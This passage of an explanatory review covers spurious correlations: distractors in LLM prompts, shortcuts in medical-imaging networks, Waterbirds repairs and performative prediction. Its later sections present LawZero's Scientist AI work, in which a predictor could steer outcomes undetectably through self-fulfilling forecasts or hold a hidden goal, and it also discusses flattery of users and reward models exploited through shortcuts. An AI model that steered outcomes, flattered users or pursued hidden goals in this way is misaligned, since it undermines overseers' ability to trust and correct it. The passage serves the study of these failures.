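With a = 0.2, the head reads 25% more from the rest of the prompt. The researchers used simple factual questions to choose about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total. Blocking these heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four other tasks, including GSM-DC and the test by Shi and others. The models were small, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and lacked the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so larger assistants may work differently.

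Length contributes but is a weaker explanation. Longer distractors generally caused more instability and shortened reasoning further. However, in Zhu and colleagues' tests, fillers lengthened the prompt but did almost no harm.

Imitation may explain errors like the one about the kiwis. School problems usually contain only the numbers a pupil needs, so a model trained on them could learn to use every number in a problem. Mirzadeh and others suggested that models turn statements into arithmetic operations without understanding them. Malek and colleagues found a related form of imitation when they changed a few characters in famous puzzles to make them trivial. Models often gave the reasoning for the original puzzle. Every model did better when the researchers also changed the story, for example from chameleons that change colour to football fans who change teams. The story does not affect the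 answer, but the familiar version had led models to repeat the solution they had learned.

Training a model to be helpful may also make it more sensitive to irrelevant context. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on an older version of MMLU-Pro, the worst-tail degradation of Gemma 4 12B rose from 24.5 points before this training to 40.7 after it. Its accuracy without distractors also rose, from 58.5% to 78.5%, so there were more correct answers that distractors could change.

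Jiang and colleagues looked for influential words by deleting one at a time. When a deletion changed the model's most likely next word, they asked the same model whether deleting that word would change its prediction. Two Qwen models wrongly answered no in 31% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and two Gemma models did so in 11% to 46%. Some of the changes in prediction were minor. In one example, deleting "and" changed the prediction from "complete" to "significant", but the two words had been nearly tied, with probabilities of 14.4% and 12.1%. The results still show that asking a model what influenced its prediction is unreliable.

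### When an odd detail is a clue

A model may be right to respond to a strange detail. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers say what is relevant. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may have a reason, such as a rule that small ones don't count, so a listener can sensibly ask about it. A hesitant tone in a patient's message might likewise reflect the patient's condition. Models also shift their answers towards opinions that a user mentions, which is harder to defend when the question has a factual answer.

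Text that doesn't contain the answer can also help legitimately. The sentence about Paris doesn't mention Germany, but it raised the score for "Berlin" because it showed what kind of answer to give. Column names such as "bedrooms" and "price" would help a model predict house prices, while "X0" and "First_Variable" carry no information about artificial data.

This defence could excuse a model for responding with a question about the small kiwis' relevance, but not for subtracting them without comment. It also cannot explain why random letter strings would change an answer.

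### Training and filtering

Telling a model to be careful has had mixed results. Shi and others found that an instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped 2023 models. Rodionov and colleagues asked models for maximum reasoning effort. With Shakespeare in the prompt, this raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 67.0% to 70.9% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 64.0% to 61.8%.

Lee and colleagues compared several remedies on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One was fine-tuning on worked examples with distractors. Another was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The ordinary averages of the 11 scores, all measured with distractors in the prompt, were:

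| Remedy | Random document | Random chat | Similar passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 43.0 | 34.4 |
| Special prompt | 46.6 | 42.8 | 35.5 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 31.9 | 25.9 | 25.2 |
| Reward for right answers | 47.7 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Reward also for finding the useful information | 51.0 | 47.5 | 42.9 |

The last remedy rewards the model for identifying the helpful part of the prompt as well as for its final answer. If only the answer were rewarded, a model that was distracted but guessed correctly would get the same reward as one that used the right information. Lee and colleagues report a 55% improvement with random documents, but the individual scores show a gain of about 9%. The remedy also improved performance on clean prompts, so part of the gain probably reflects better general problem-solving.

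Rodionov and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, but mostly in restoring the length of the reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples that mostly contained added irrelevant text. Its reasoning then stayed almost as long with Shakespeare in the prompt as without, but the Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning. A long series of unrelated questions lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, slightly more than the 5.4 before fine-tuning.

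In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve problems despite misleading hints that it wrote itself. The hints improved as the model did. Across three tests, distractors lowered the accuracy of a version of Qwen3-4B by an average of 10.5 points before this training and 8.1 points after it. On the arithmetic test with irrelevant sentences, the loss stayed at about 3 points. The training hints were half-true mathematical arguments, which may explain why the model learned to resist misleading text better than merely irrelevant text. In the same tests, three models that other researchers had trained with helpful hints lost slightly more accuracy to distractors than the original model did, as one would expect if they had learned to rely on whatever a prompt contained.

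Another approach is to remove the irrelevant text. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had produced with an extract from Shakespeare in the prompt and told the model to recheck everything. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the extract stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when they removed it, close to the 72.7% it reached when the prompt had never included the extract. This approach requires someone to identify the irrelevant text, as does Kukreja and colleagues' method of blocking attention heads, which requires someone to mark which part of the prompt to block.

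In practice, a program has to identify irrelevant context before it can discard it. Lee and colleagues tested three automatic methods for rewriting or organising prompts, and none noticeably improved robustness. The methods relied on language models that were also affected by the distractors, and sometimes deleted information the task required. Jiang and colleagues' program finds the most influential word in the prompt that the model classifies as unnecessary, blocks the model's direct access to that word and generates the answer again. This raised accuracy by up to 8.9 points on a mathematics test. The smallest model had the largest average gain, 3.9 points.

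Filtering also has to depend on the question, because the remark about the five small kiwis would matter if the question were how many of Sunday's kiwis were at least average size.

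## How is reliance on an irrelevant variable detected and removed?

When a model's inputs are columns in a table, an analyst can measure how much the model uses a column that seems irrelevant. But a network that classifies X-rays may rely on something nobody listed as a variable, such as the style of a label in the corner of the image. Many of the known cases of such reliance come from medical imaging, where researchers can check for it by testing a network on patients from another hospital.

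### A new hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested it on new images from both and on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Its ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, was:

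| Test images | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored higher on the mixture than on either hospital alone because 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the NIH. In the mixture, most images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861. The hospital was also easy to recognise, since a network trained to do so was right on more than 99.9% of images from the two institutions.

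Within each hospital, the network did about as well as one trained on that hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750), so the extra images had not made it noticeably better at finding pneumonia. Knowing the hospital does help predict pneumonia in the combined data, but a doctor already knows which hospital the patient is in.

To test whether the difference in rates was responsible, the researchers assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the mixture. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network did better on the mixture but did not improve in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the score of 0.815 is uncertain by about ±0.07.

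In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their images of infected patients came from one source and their images of other people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar network from 408 images of COVID-19, mostly cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 images from the NIH. The network lost half of its predictive performance on images from the region of Valencia, in Spain. Simpler models did not narrow the gap. The gap also remained when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so the loss was not simply due to milder disease in the Spanish images.

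One popular remedy trains a network to form representations that cannot be used to identify which source an image came from. It cannot help with data like these, because a network that discarded everything related to the source would also discard the information it needs for the diagnosis.

Some shortcuts also work in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could infer a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If either variable correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a network that uses it will also perform well in the new hospital, and testing it there will not reveal the shortcut. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of the disease.

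### Changing only the suspect detail

Radiographers put a small marker on X-rays to show left and right, and its style varies between hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that a model for detecting COVID-19 relied on these markers, because saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences the output, often highlighted them. They swapped the markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the second.

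As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No patch lowered the odds in the positive image as much as the marker did, and only four raised them more in the negative one. This test used only one pair of images, so it shows that a marker can determine a prediction but not how often it does.

Researchers can also cover part of an image. If a network still detects a disease when the diseased organ is hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts from this test on chest X-rays, but no sign of them when networks detected glaucoma from photographs of the eye. Finding no shortcut this way does not rule one out, because a network may use the right region of the image but the wrong feature of it.

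*RoentMod* presents a model that makes more realistic edits to chest X-rays to expose and correct shortcuts. The paper lists common shortcuts: markers of the hospital or ward, the patient's age, sex and size, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

*Causal-HalBench* (2025) applies the same idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It alters the context around an object and checks whether the answers change. Nearly all the models were sensitive to context. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored lowest on one measure of sensitivity, at 1.8%, but it was also less accurate than the others, and a model's answers can be stable but wrong.

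### Accuracy by group

Shiori Sagawa and others introduced the Waterbirds dataset in 2019. It consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In most of the training images, the background matches the bird. A model that relies on the background does well on average but badly on birds whose background doesn't match, so researchers report accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background.

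A simplified version shows how much an average can hide. Suppose half the birds are water birds, and the last layer of a network receives two numbers. S is a noisy reading of the bird's shape: +1 for a water bird or −1 for a land bird, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. B is the background, +1 for water and −1 for land, and it matches the bird in 95% of the images. The most accurate rule adds up

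5.56·S + 2.94·B

and answers "water bird" if the total is positive. The 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05). The accuracy of this rule and of a rule that uses only shape is:

| Rule | Matching background | Other background | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 99.5% | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| Shape only | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Someone who saw only the averages would choose the rule that uses the background. The rule that ignores the background does better when fewer than about 80% of new images have matching backgrounds. In Puli and colleagues' experiments on the actual Waterbirds images, ordinary training reached only 70.8% accuracy on the worst group.

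Larger models do not necessarily do better by this standard. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluated 194 vision-language models from 16 families. When models differed only in size, the larger ones were on average 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. But they were 4.2% less accurate on the worst group of UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which the background and a nearby object can both mislead.

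### Shuffling an input

With a table, an analyst can shuffle the values of one column among the test examples and measure how much the error rises. For a least-squares model tested in its training setting, the mean squared error rises by

2 · (weight)² · (variance of the input)

because each prediction changes by the weight times the difference between two unrelated values of the input.

An input with variance 1 and weight 1 adds 2 to the error when shuffled. If the table also contains an exact copy of that input, and the model gives each a weight of 0.5, its predictions stay the same, but shuffling either column adds only 0.5. With ten identical columns that share the weight equally, shuffling any one adds 0.02, and an analyst who dropped every column with a small effect would drop all ten. Shuffling the identical columns together, in the same order, adds 2 again, but the analyst has to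 know which columns to group.

A large increase in error after shuffling can also mislead. In the running example, the model gives a weight of 0.5 to both the cause X1, with variance 1, and the effect X2, with variance 3. Shuffling X1 adds 0.5 to the error, and shuffling X2 adds 1.5. The test correctly measures how much the model uses each input, but an analyst who took it as a measure of what determines the target would wrongly rank X2 above X1.

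### Searching a model's errors

Researchers who don't already suspect a particular variable can collect a model's mistakes and look for common causes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for vision-language models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. The researchers then asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from a spurious correlation, and people checked its suggestions, which left 194 errors. For example, an umbrella in an image can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy even though the sun is visibly shining.

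For each remaining case, they generated ten images with the suspect feature and ten without it. They kept the case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The resulting test, SpuriVerse, covers 124 spurious correlations. Scores for five of the 15 models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
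|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images, partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models probably make similar mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test, and on those the best model, o4-mini, scored only 11 points above chance. The ordinary questions come from the same sources but differ in content, so some of the gap may reflect other kinds of difficulty. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

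SpuriVerse itself contains a shortcut. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the correct answers are option B, and it shuffled the options before using the test. Without shuffling, a program that ignored the image and always chose B would score higher than every model in the table on both kinds of image.

This kind of search needs a task with known answers. *SPELUNKA* (2026) proposes a way to find and meaningfully label unanticipated associations in vision-language models without specifying a task.

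### Information that is present and information that is used

In 2024 Brandon Hill and others trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the ROC-AUC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, says the predictions have no medical basis. It points to confounding variables such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Age and sex may also contribute, since both can affect how a knee looks and correlate with diet.

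These scores show that the X-rays contain information related to diet, but a network trained to detect arthritis in the same X-rays might not use it.

Likewise, a network's representation can contain information that its output does not depend on. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a set of tools for finding shortcuts in representations of medical images, cites evidence that such representations can reveal patients' demographic attributes. This does not establish that the output depends on those attributes. In the simplified bird example, setting the weight on B to zero stops the background from affecting the output, although the background can still be read from the representation without error. To find out whether the output depends on a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they varied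 how informative the hospital was during training.

Researchers can also check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one possible shortcut. If such a classifier can separate images with COVID-19 from images without it, a diagnostic model could use the same shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were enough to separate the images in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The classifiers can detect only the shortcuts their designers thought of, so those three datasets may still contain others.

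### Repairing a classifier of birds

Group DRO, which Sagawa and others tested on Waterbirds in 2019, gives more influence during training to whichever group of images currently has the largest error. Each combination of bird and background can be a group. In the simplified example, birds on the wrong background have the largest error as long as the weight on B is positive. Training therefore lowers that weight to zero, where accuracy is 95.2% in every group. Group DRO needs a background label for every training image, whereas invariant risk minimisation needs only images sorted into environments.

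In 2022 Polina Kirichenko and others showed that *retraining the last layer* can be enough to remove reliance on the background. The analyst leaves the rest of the network unchanged and refits the last layer on images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. The background now matches the bird half the time, so its best weight is ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, while the weight on shape stays at 5.56. The balanced set can be much smaller than the original training set, because the last layer has few weights to estimate. This method works if the representation already contains the bird's shape, even if the original output made too little use of it, but it cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers discarded.

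Another repair is to add edited copies of the training examples. A designer could paste every bird onto the opposite background, keep the label and add the new image to the training set. The background would then match the bird in exactly half the images.

Kaushik and others instead edited the relevant part of film reviews, by asking people to rewrite each review so that the opposite rating applied, without unnecessary changes. A favourable version of a hostile review of a horror film still contained the word "horror", so the word no longer indicated the rating, and a classifier trained on both versions gave it little weight. The people rewriting the reviews only needed to know what makes a review favourable and did not have to guess which words might become shortcuts. In the later study, Kaushik and colleagues found that a simple classifier was 3.7% to 17.8% more accurate on Yelp reviews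 when trained on these human edits than when trained on automatic rewrites.

Researchers still use Waterbirds to test new methods, some of which try to work without background labels. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) draw random subsamples of the training images and fit a separate last layer to each. They then train a classifier on unlabelled images from the new setting to perform well under the least favourable mixture of those layers' predictions. The proportion of images from each group varies by chance between subsamples, which helps prepare the classifier for changes in those proportions. Kim and colleagues report that the method substantially outperforms existing ones on datasets with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds. However, large subsamples would all have nearly the same proportions,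 so they may not vary enough when some groups are rare.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a repair to much larger models. It sorts training examples by whether they contain evidence of the object and whether they contain a misleading background. It then tries to remove the model's associations between objects and backgrounds without damaging its ability to recognise objects.

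### Repairing vision-language models

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to resist shortcuts in general. They fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations in SpuriVerse and tested them on others. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, new shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, new shortcuts | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
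| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Generated images with shortcuts | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Both | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

They suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had relied on shortcuts there too. This is plausible, since an umbrella usually does mean rain. But so many of the correct answers are in position B that the models may have learned to favour B, which would raise their scores on SpuriVerse and lower them on ordinary questions. Favouring B would only give a score somewhat above 60%, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Repeating the experiment with shuffled options would show how much it contributed.

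A warning in the prompt helped less but also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions less. Telling GPT-4o to describe potentially misleading features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 80.5% to 78.6%. Asking it only to reason step by step raised accuracy on the original images to just 25.0%.

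### When one shortcut replaces another

Stopping a model from using one shortcut can make it rely more on another. According to Dartmouth Health, when Hill and others stopped their networks from using one irrelevant element of the knee X-rays, the networks learned to use another that they had not used before. The networks could also identify the year in which an X-ray was taken. Zhiheng Li and others, who created UrbanCars, reported in 2023 that methods that reduced a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

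Suppose we add a second effect of the target to the running example, X3 = Y + noise, with independent noise of variance 1. The best predictor then gives X1, X2 and X3 weights of one third each. If an analyst identifies X2 as a shortcut, removes it and retrains the model, the weight on X3 rises to one half, because X3 was partly redundant while X2 was available.

An analyst who knew about both effects could remove them, but most tests require a guess about what might be irrelevant. Even a search through a model's errors depends on somebody recognising what the errors have in common. Physicists can get a list of irrelevant variations from theory, and Freeborn requires such a list before he will certify a learned variable. Nobody has a comparable theory for photographs or X-rays, so researchers mostly test for the kinds of shortcut that earlier models used.

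## Can a predictor ignore who asks and what its answer causes?

A physicist's model of the weather leaves out the forecaster and the person who asked for the forecast because neither affects the rain. But in other cases, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a respected institute publishes a high probability that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A trained model's answer may also depend on who is asking, for example if its training rewarded answers that people liked.

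### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose that publishing a probability p that the bank will fail makes the true probability

0.2 + 0.6p

Without a published forecast, the probability is 0.2. Publishing 0.2 raises it to 0.32, and publishing 0.32 raises it to 0.392. Only a published forecast of 0.5 equals the probability that results from publishing it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast *performative* if it influences its own target. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the outcomes that follow from using it, as 0.5 is in the bank example. They give conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model with nearly the smallest possible error. In the bank example, each round of retraining closes 40% of the remaining gap, so after ten rounds the forecast is within 0.002 of 0.5.

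Retraining can also make a forecast alternate between two values without settling. If drivers avoid a road when they expect a traffic jam, the probability of a jam might be 1 − p when the published forecast is p. Publishing 0.2 then makes the probability 0.8, and publishing 0.8 makes it 0.2 again. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a version of retraining that prevents large jumps. Moving only halfway from 0.2 to 0.8 would reach the stable forecast, 0.5, in one step.

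A stable forecast is not necessarily the one with the smallest error. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) contrasts it with the *performatively optimal* forecast, which has the smallest error on the outcomes it produces. For the bank, the average squared error is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p):

| Published forecast | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
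| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The stable forecast has the largest error. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have smaller errors because they make the outcome easier to predict, although neither matches how often the bank fails. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes other cases in which methods designed to find stable points end up at the worst one.

Training that scored forecasts after publication would therefore push the model towards 0 or 1. If the true probability of failure were 0.2 + 0.7p instead, publishing 0 would give an error of 0.2, and publishing 1 would give an error of 0.1. Training would then favour the forecast that makes the bank most likely to fail, even though nobody had given the model a goal about banks.

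### Answers that cannot affect their own score

One protection is to train on outcomes that are already fixed. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls this *postdiction*. GPT-3, an early language model, learned to guess the next word of texts people had already written, so its guesses could not change the right answer.

The same essay describes how the protection can fail. Suppose traders secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices while it is still learning. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Predictions of a rise then come true more often than predictions of a fall, and the model gradually stops predicting falls. The essay suggests telling the model what the traders saw and did, so it can attribute the rise to their purchases.

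Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed another protection in 2017, the *counterfactual oracle*. The training program hides a random sample of answers from everyone, perhaps one in a hundred, and scores only those, by comparing them with what happens. In the bank example, a hidden answer leaves the probability of failure at 0.2, so the best answer is 0.2. The oracle gives the same answer when people will read it, if it cannot tell which answers the program will hide.

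An oracle of this kind predicts what would happen if no one read its answer. That is useful to a regulator who wants to know the bank's underlying condition, but less useful to a customer, because publishing the answer has raised the probability to 0.32. Hiding one answer in a hundred also means asking 100 questions for each score. The protection fails if a hidden answer can influence events by some other route, a worry that *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* raises.

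In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues adapt the idea by asking instead what the probability of the event would be if the model's answer were q. Asking this for different values of q would recover the whole relation, 0.2 + 0.6q. They say that ensuring accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

### Marking what people said

*Scientist AI* is a project of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, compares the kind of predictor it aims to build to the laws of physics. The laws yield predictions without preferring any outcome, and he argues that a trained predictor could do the same.

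An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so its answer may reflect what a particular kind of writer would say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking every training record as either a *factual observation*, which is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement, or a *communication act*, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a flat-Earth website claimed that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, the data would record only that the website made the claim.

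The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why the source made it. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a source would make it 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Learning that the source made the claim raises the probability that it is true to

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%

If a claim has a 10% probability of being true, and a source would make it 90% of the time whether or not it is true, the probability stays at 10% after the source makes the claim. The source's statement is therefore statistically irrelevant to whether the claim is true. A model that imitated the source would still repeat the claim 90% of the time.

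The same applies to the person asking. If a user writes "I believe this treatment works", the predictor should change its estimate only to the extent that the user's opinion is evidence about the treatment. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says this should prevent the predictor from flattering users. Marking the text gives the model a way to represent the user's opinion separately from the facts, but it does not delete information about the user.

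Outside science and mathematics, most of the data would be communication acts, so the model would have few marked facts to learn from. Bengio and colleagues assume that it would still learn to use the distinction there, and they recommend testing this. They specify what the marking must achieve but have not published a finished method.

### Keeping consequences out of the training signal

LawZero's second requirement, *consequence-invariance*, is that the training signal may not reward or penalise a predictor for the actual or expected effects of its answers. This rules out training on users' approval and choosing between saved versions of the model by how accurate their forecasts proved after release.

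Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a marker that moves one step left or right on each turn. The probability that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. A predictor could publish 3/4 whenever the marker is left of position 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. This would keep the marker near 10, and nobody could detect the steering by comparing forecasts with outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape the data even when no efficient test can distinguish its predictions from the true outcomes.

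The formal version of consequence-invariance is a symmetry. If two possible futures are equally probable beforehand and the past does not distinguish them, swapping them should leave the predictions unchanged. For the marker, swapping left and right gives

(forecast of "right" at z) + (forecast of "right" at −z) = 1

The predictor that steers towards 10 violates this symmetry, because it publishes 3/4 at both 5 and −5. But a predictor that steers towards 0 satisfies it, because it publishes 1/4 at 5 and 3/4 at −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require only the training process to respect the symmetry, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it through ordinary errors.

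A predictor trained this way could still forecast consequences when asked. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Someone else could forecast how his playing badly would affect the result without wanting Brazil to lose. In the bank example, the predictor should be able to forecast that publishing q would make the probability of failure 0.2 + 0.6q, even though its training never rewarded it for causing or preventing a failure.

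A separate program, called the *scaffold*, decides what to publish. It looks for an answer that would still be correct after publication, which is 0.5 for the bank. Bengio and colleagues describe such answers as more accurate. The 0.5 forecast matches how often the bank would fail, but it has the largest squared error in the table.

Before releasing a forecast, the scaffold uses the predictor to compare the risk of harm with and without publication. Publishing a forecast of 0.5 would raise the odds of failure from 1:4 to 1:1, increasing the log odds by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the designers had set the limit on this increase at 1, the scaffold would give no forecast. The complete system therefore responds to consequences, but through rules people can inspect.

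### How strong is the safety result?

Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They choose a harmful event and call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind these checks would raise the odds of the event by more than a set limit. They prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

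The proof is short, so the argument depends mainly on whether R and C are small. To suggest that R is small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to seriously harm them all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

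They present this number only as an illustration, and the errors are unlikely to be independent. A predictor that treated all flattering replies as harmless could make thousands of these errors from that one fault. If 1% of predictors had the fault and it was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but could not establish it on their own.

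They expect C to be small because no signal rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions. But a constraint on the signal need not determine what a model learns. In the experiments on simplicity bias, networks preferred the digit to the vehicle, even though both predicted the label equally well and nobody rewarded that preference. A network could similarly acquire an unrewarded goal because it happened to accompany something that improved the network's predictions.

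Bengio and colleagues include such accidents in C. They reply that a predictor with a hidden goal would have to make many coordinated errors, which training penalises, or reveal the goal in the written explanations the system generates. They argue that, with enough training, the predictor would approach the honest probabilities implied by its data. This reply is weaker for self-fulfilling forecasts, because the predictor that steered the marker was never wrong about an outcome. In such cases, protection depends on the symmetry condition and the scaffold's rules.

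The result also assumes that the honest probabilities would keep the risk within the limit, which may not hold if the data contain too little information about a hazard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The case does not cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger systems that act in the world.

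### When the overseer leaves the room

As an extreme case of the objection about what a model learns, suppose developers train a very powerful model to match a philosopher's answers to moral questions. The model represents the world as quantum fields, with no built-in concept of a person or a belief. It could match the training answers by predicting the philosopher's judgements, the sound waves in part of the room, or the contents of the computer memory that stores the answers. If the philosopher left after training, a model that had learned to predict the sound waves would keep predicting them, even though they no longer carried any moral judgements.

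A sceptic replies that developers routinely test models on examples kept out of training and adjust any model that fails. Training on large amounts of English also strongly rewards a model for learning how its internal concepts relate to human ones, but offers little reward for learning where a document is stored. The sceptic expects the problem to appear very late, if at all, and to produce obvious errors that a company would have a financial reason to fix.

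The proponent answers that the philosopher was also present for the examples kept out of training, so good results on them do not show which of the three the model learned. Only the answers the philosopher would have given after leaving could settle this, and nobody records those. The quantum model is the extreme case, but a less powerful model could also learn something that merely accompanied the overseer.

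This is the problem of underspecification, since the training data may not determine whether the model relies on the overseer's judgement or on things that happened to accompany it. An experimenter could separate some of these variables, for instance by moving the philosopher to another room, but only the ones somebody had thought of. The sceptic has a good case that a model predicting sound waves would soon produce nonsense, but a model that had learned what usually pleases the philosopher would be harder to catch, because its answers would still sound sensible.

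### Reward models that hardly use the image

Developers often replace human judges with a *reward model*, which learns to score answers from people's or programs' preferences. They then train another model to earn high scores. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested reward models that score answers to questions about images. On average, the models identified the better of two answers 91.4% of the time on new examples from their own training datasets, but only 68.1% of the time on other datasets.

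Removing the images at test time lowered the models' average accuracy on their own datasets by only 2.8 percentage points, so the models could identify most of the better answers from the text alone. The researchers who built one dataset had made bad answers by adding false details to good ones, so descriptions unrelated to the question became a sign of a bad answer. The reward model trained on this dataset scored 100% on it but only 47.8% on one of the others, slightly worse than guessing.

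Li and colleagues measured how much the shortcuts mattered by training a second reward model on text alone. On other datasets, the ordinary models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on examples the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Some of that gap may exist because the examples it got wrong are harder. Longer answers were often preferred, but the text-only models stayed accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths, so length was not the only shortcut.

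Li and colleagues then used the text-only model to find training examples where the shortcuts failed, and gave those examples more weight. Average accuracy on other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. This method requires knowing that the image is the neglected input, but not which text features are misleading.

### Flattery and awareness of tests

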